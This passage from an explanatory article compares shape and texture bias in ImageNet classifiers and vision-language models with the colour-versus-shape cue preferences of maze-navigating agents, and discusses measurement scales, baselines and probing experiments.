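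*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the effect of language. It tested classifiers on small cue-conflict images and found that standard ones mainly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model that can answer questions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many of them on the original conflict images. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 but below people. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4V and the first Gemini Pro Vision, so the exact percentages may not apply to their successors.

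Rewording the question also changed the shape bias, which ranged from 49% to 72% in InternVL-Chat 1.1 with little change in accuracy. The weights and images stayed the same, so the lower figure can't mean that the model had lost the ability to recognize the shapes.

Gavrikov and colleagues also found that the few models whose answer probabilities they examined nearly always gave one answer a very high probability, and that the second most likely answer was usually not the category of the competing cue. Yet according to the researchers, the image network passes information about both cues to the language model, which then does not use one of them. A high probability for one answer is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to detect the other cue.

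A single average can also hide large differences between objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, with or without their labels, leaned more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks did, but the results varied strongly between categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) summarizes such uneven results with the median over the categories. Brown and Young's agents varied similarly between training goals.

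### Where the maze differs

Both the yellow-line agent and the early ImageNet networks followed the more local of two cues. A network can detect colour from a single pixel, but it needs a patch of pixels to detect texture and usually a larger area to detect shape. These two cases suggest, but do not establish, that networks prefer whichever cue they can detect most locally.

The ImageNet results don't support such a simple rule. Colour is the most local of the three cues, but ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without it. When Burgert and colleagues left only colour in the photographs, accuracy almost disappeared. A local cue may be easy to detect, but it doesn't help much if it is a poor predictor of the label. Brown and Young's agents are another exception, because they usually followed shape even though colour was available in every pixel of the goal.

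Colour and shape are perfect and equally useful cues in the yellow-line maze, whereas texture and shape in ImageNet are imperfect and differ in usefulness. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith note that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network may have to tell apart by their coats. The changes that raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% also lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

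ImageNet training rewards the use of texture to some extent, just as training on skin-cancer images rewards the use of ink marks. This may be why all four of the original networks favoured texture despite their different designs. The maze reward does not encourage a preference for colour in this way, so the random seed and details of the image can have more influence on which cue an agent follows.

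The tasks also require different amounts of information. Choosing among 1,000 equally common categories takes about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), but the eight pure colours in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests could convey at most 3. An ImageNet classifier therefore can't rely solely on a cue as simple as the single colour channel that may be enough for a maze agent.

ImageNet networks are trained on both cats and elephants, so each cue in a conflict image points to a familiar category. The yellow-line agent, however, saw no gems or red objects in training. It might go to the yellow gem because it follows yellow, or because it treats the unfamiliar red line as an obstacle. The word-learning agents of Hill and colleagues are more like the classifiers, because they had learned many colour or shape words before the test.

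Percentages from the two kinds of test aren't on the same scale either. A maze agent can run over an object by accident, so in the simplified mazes even a full preference produces a rate of only about 80%. A classifier has no such accidents, but shape bias leaves out every answer that follows neither cue. The standard ResNet-50 in Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiment gave such answers for about 40% of the images, so its shape bias of 19.5% means that it gave the shape answer for only 11.7% of all the images.

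Neither measure can distinguish a capable network with no preference from one that acts at random, because both would score 50%. An agent that moves at random will reach each object first about half the time, and a classifier that guesses at random will give as many shape answers as texture answers. To separate these cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek reported episode length as well as the preference rate. For classifiers, the separate accuracies for shape and texture serve the same purpose.

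The classifier studies also have a human baseline, but none of the maze studies cited here tested people, so it is unclear whether the agents' choice is unusual. A person who had earned points for reaching yellow lines might well go to the yellow gem too. Even the human figure of 95.9% for the cat-and-elephant pictures is a limited guide to what a network should do, because people have years of experience with real objects and ImageNet networks have seen only labelled photographs.

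### What carries over to the maze

Despite these differences, the classifier results suggest that cue use depends on the training data and the test images as well as on the network. Changing the training images moved the same ResNet-50 design from a strong texture bias to a strong shape bias, and combining shape and texture in a different way weakened the texture bias. In the maze, replacing the red line with a green one changed many agents' choices, as did replacing the textured floor with a plain one. A claim that convolutional networks prefer colour, or that they prefer shape, is therefore too general unless it specifies the training and the test.

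A conflict test in the maze could also miss as much as it did with AlexNet, because an agent that always runs to the yellow gem may still have learned a great deal about lines. Researchers could check by freezing the agent and training a decoder to tell lines from gems of the same colour. To test whether the agent can also act on what it has learned, they could put a red line alone in the maze. An agent that runs straight to the line has learned to pursue more than yellow, even if it chooses the gem whenever it can see both.
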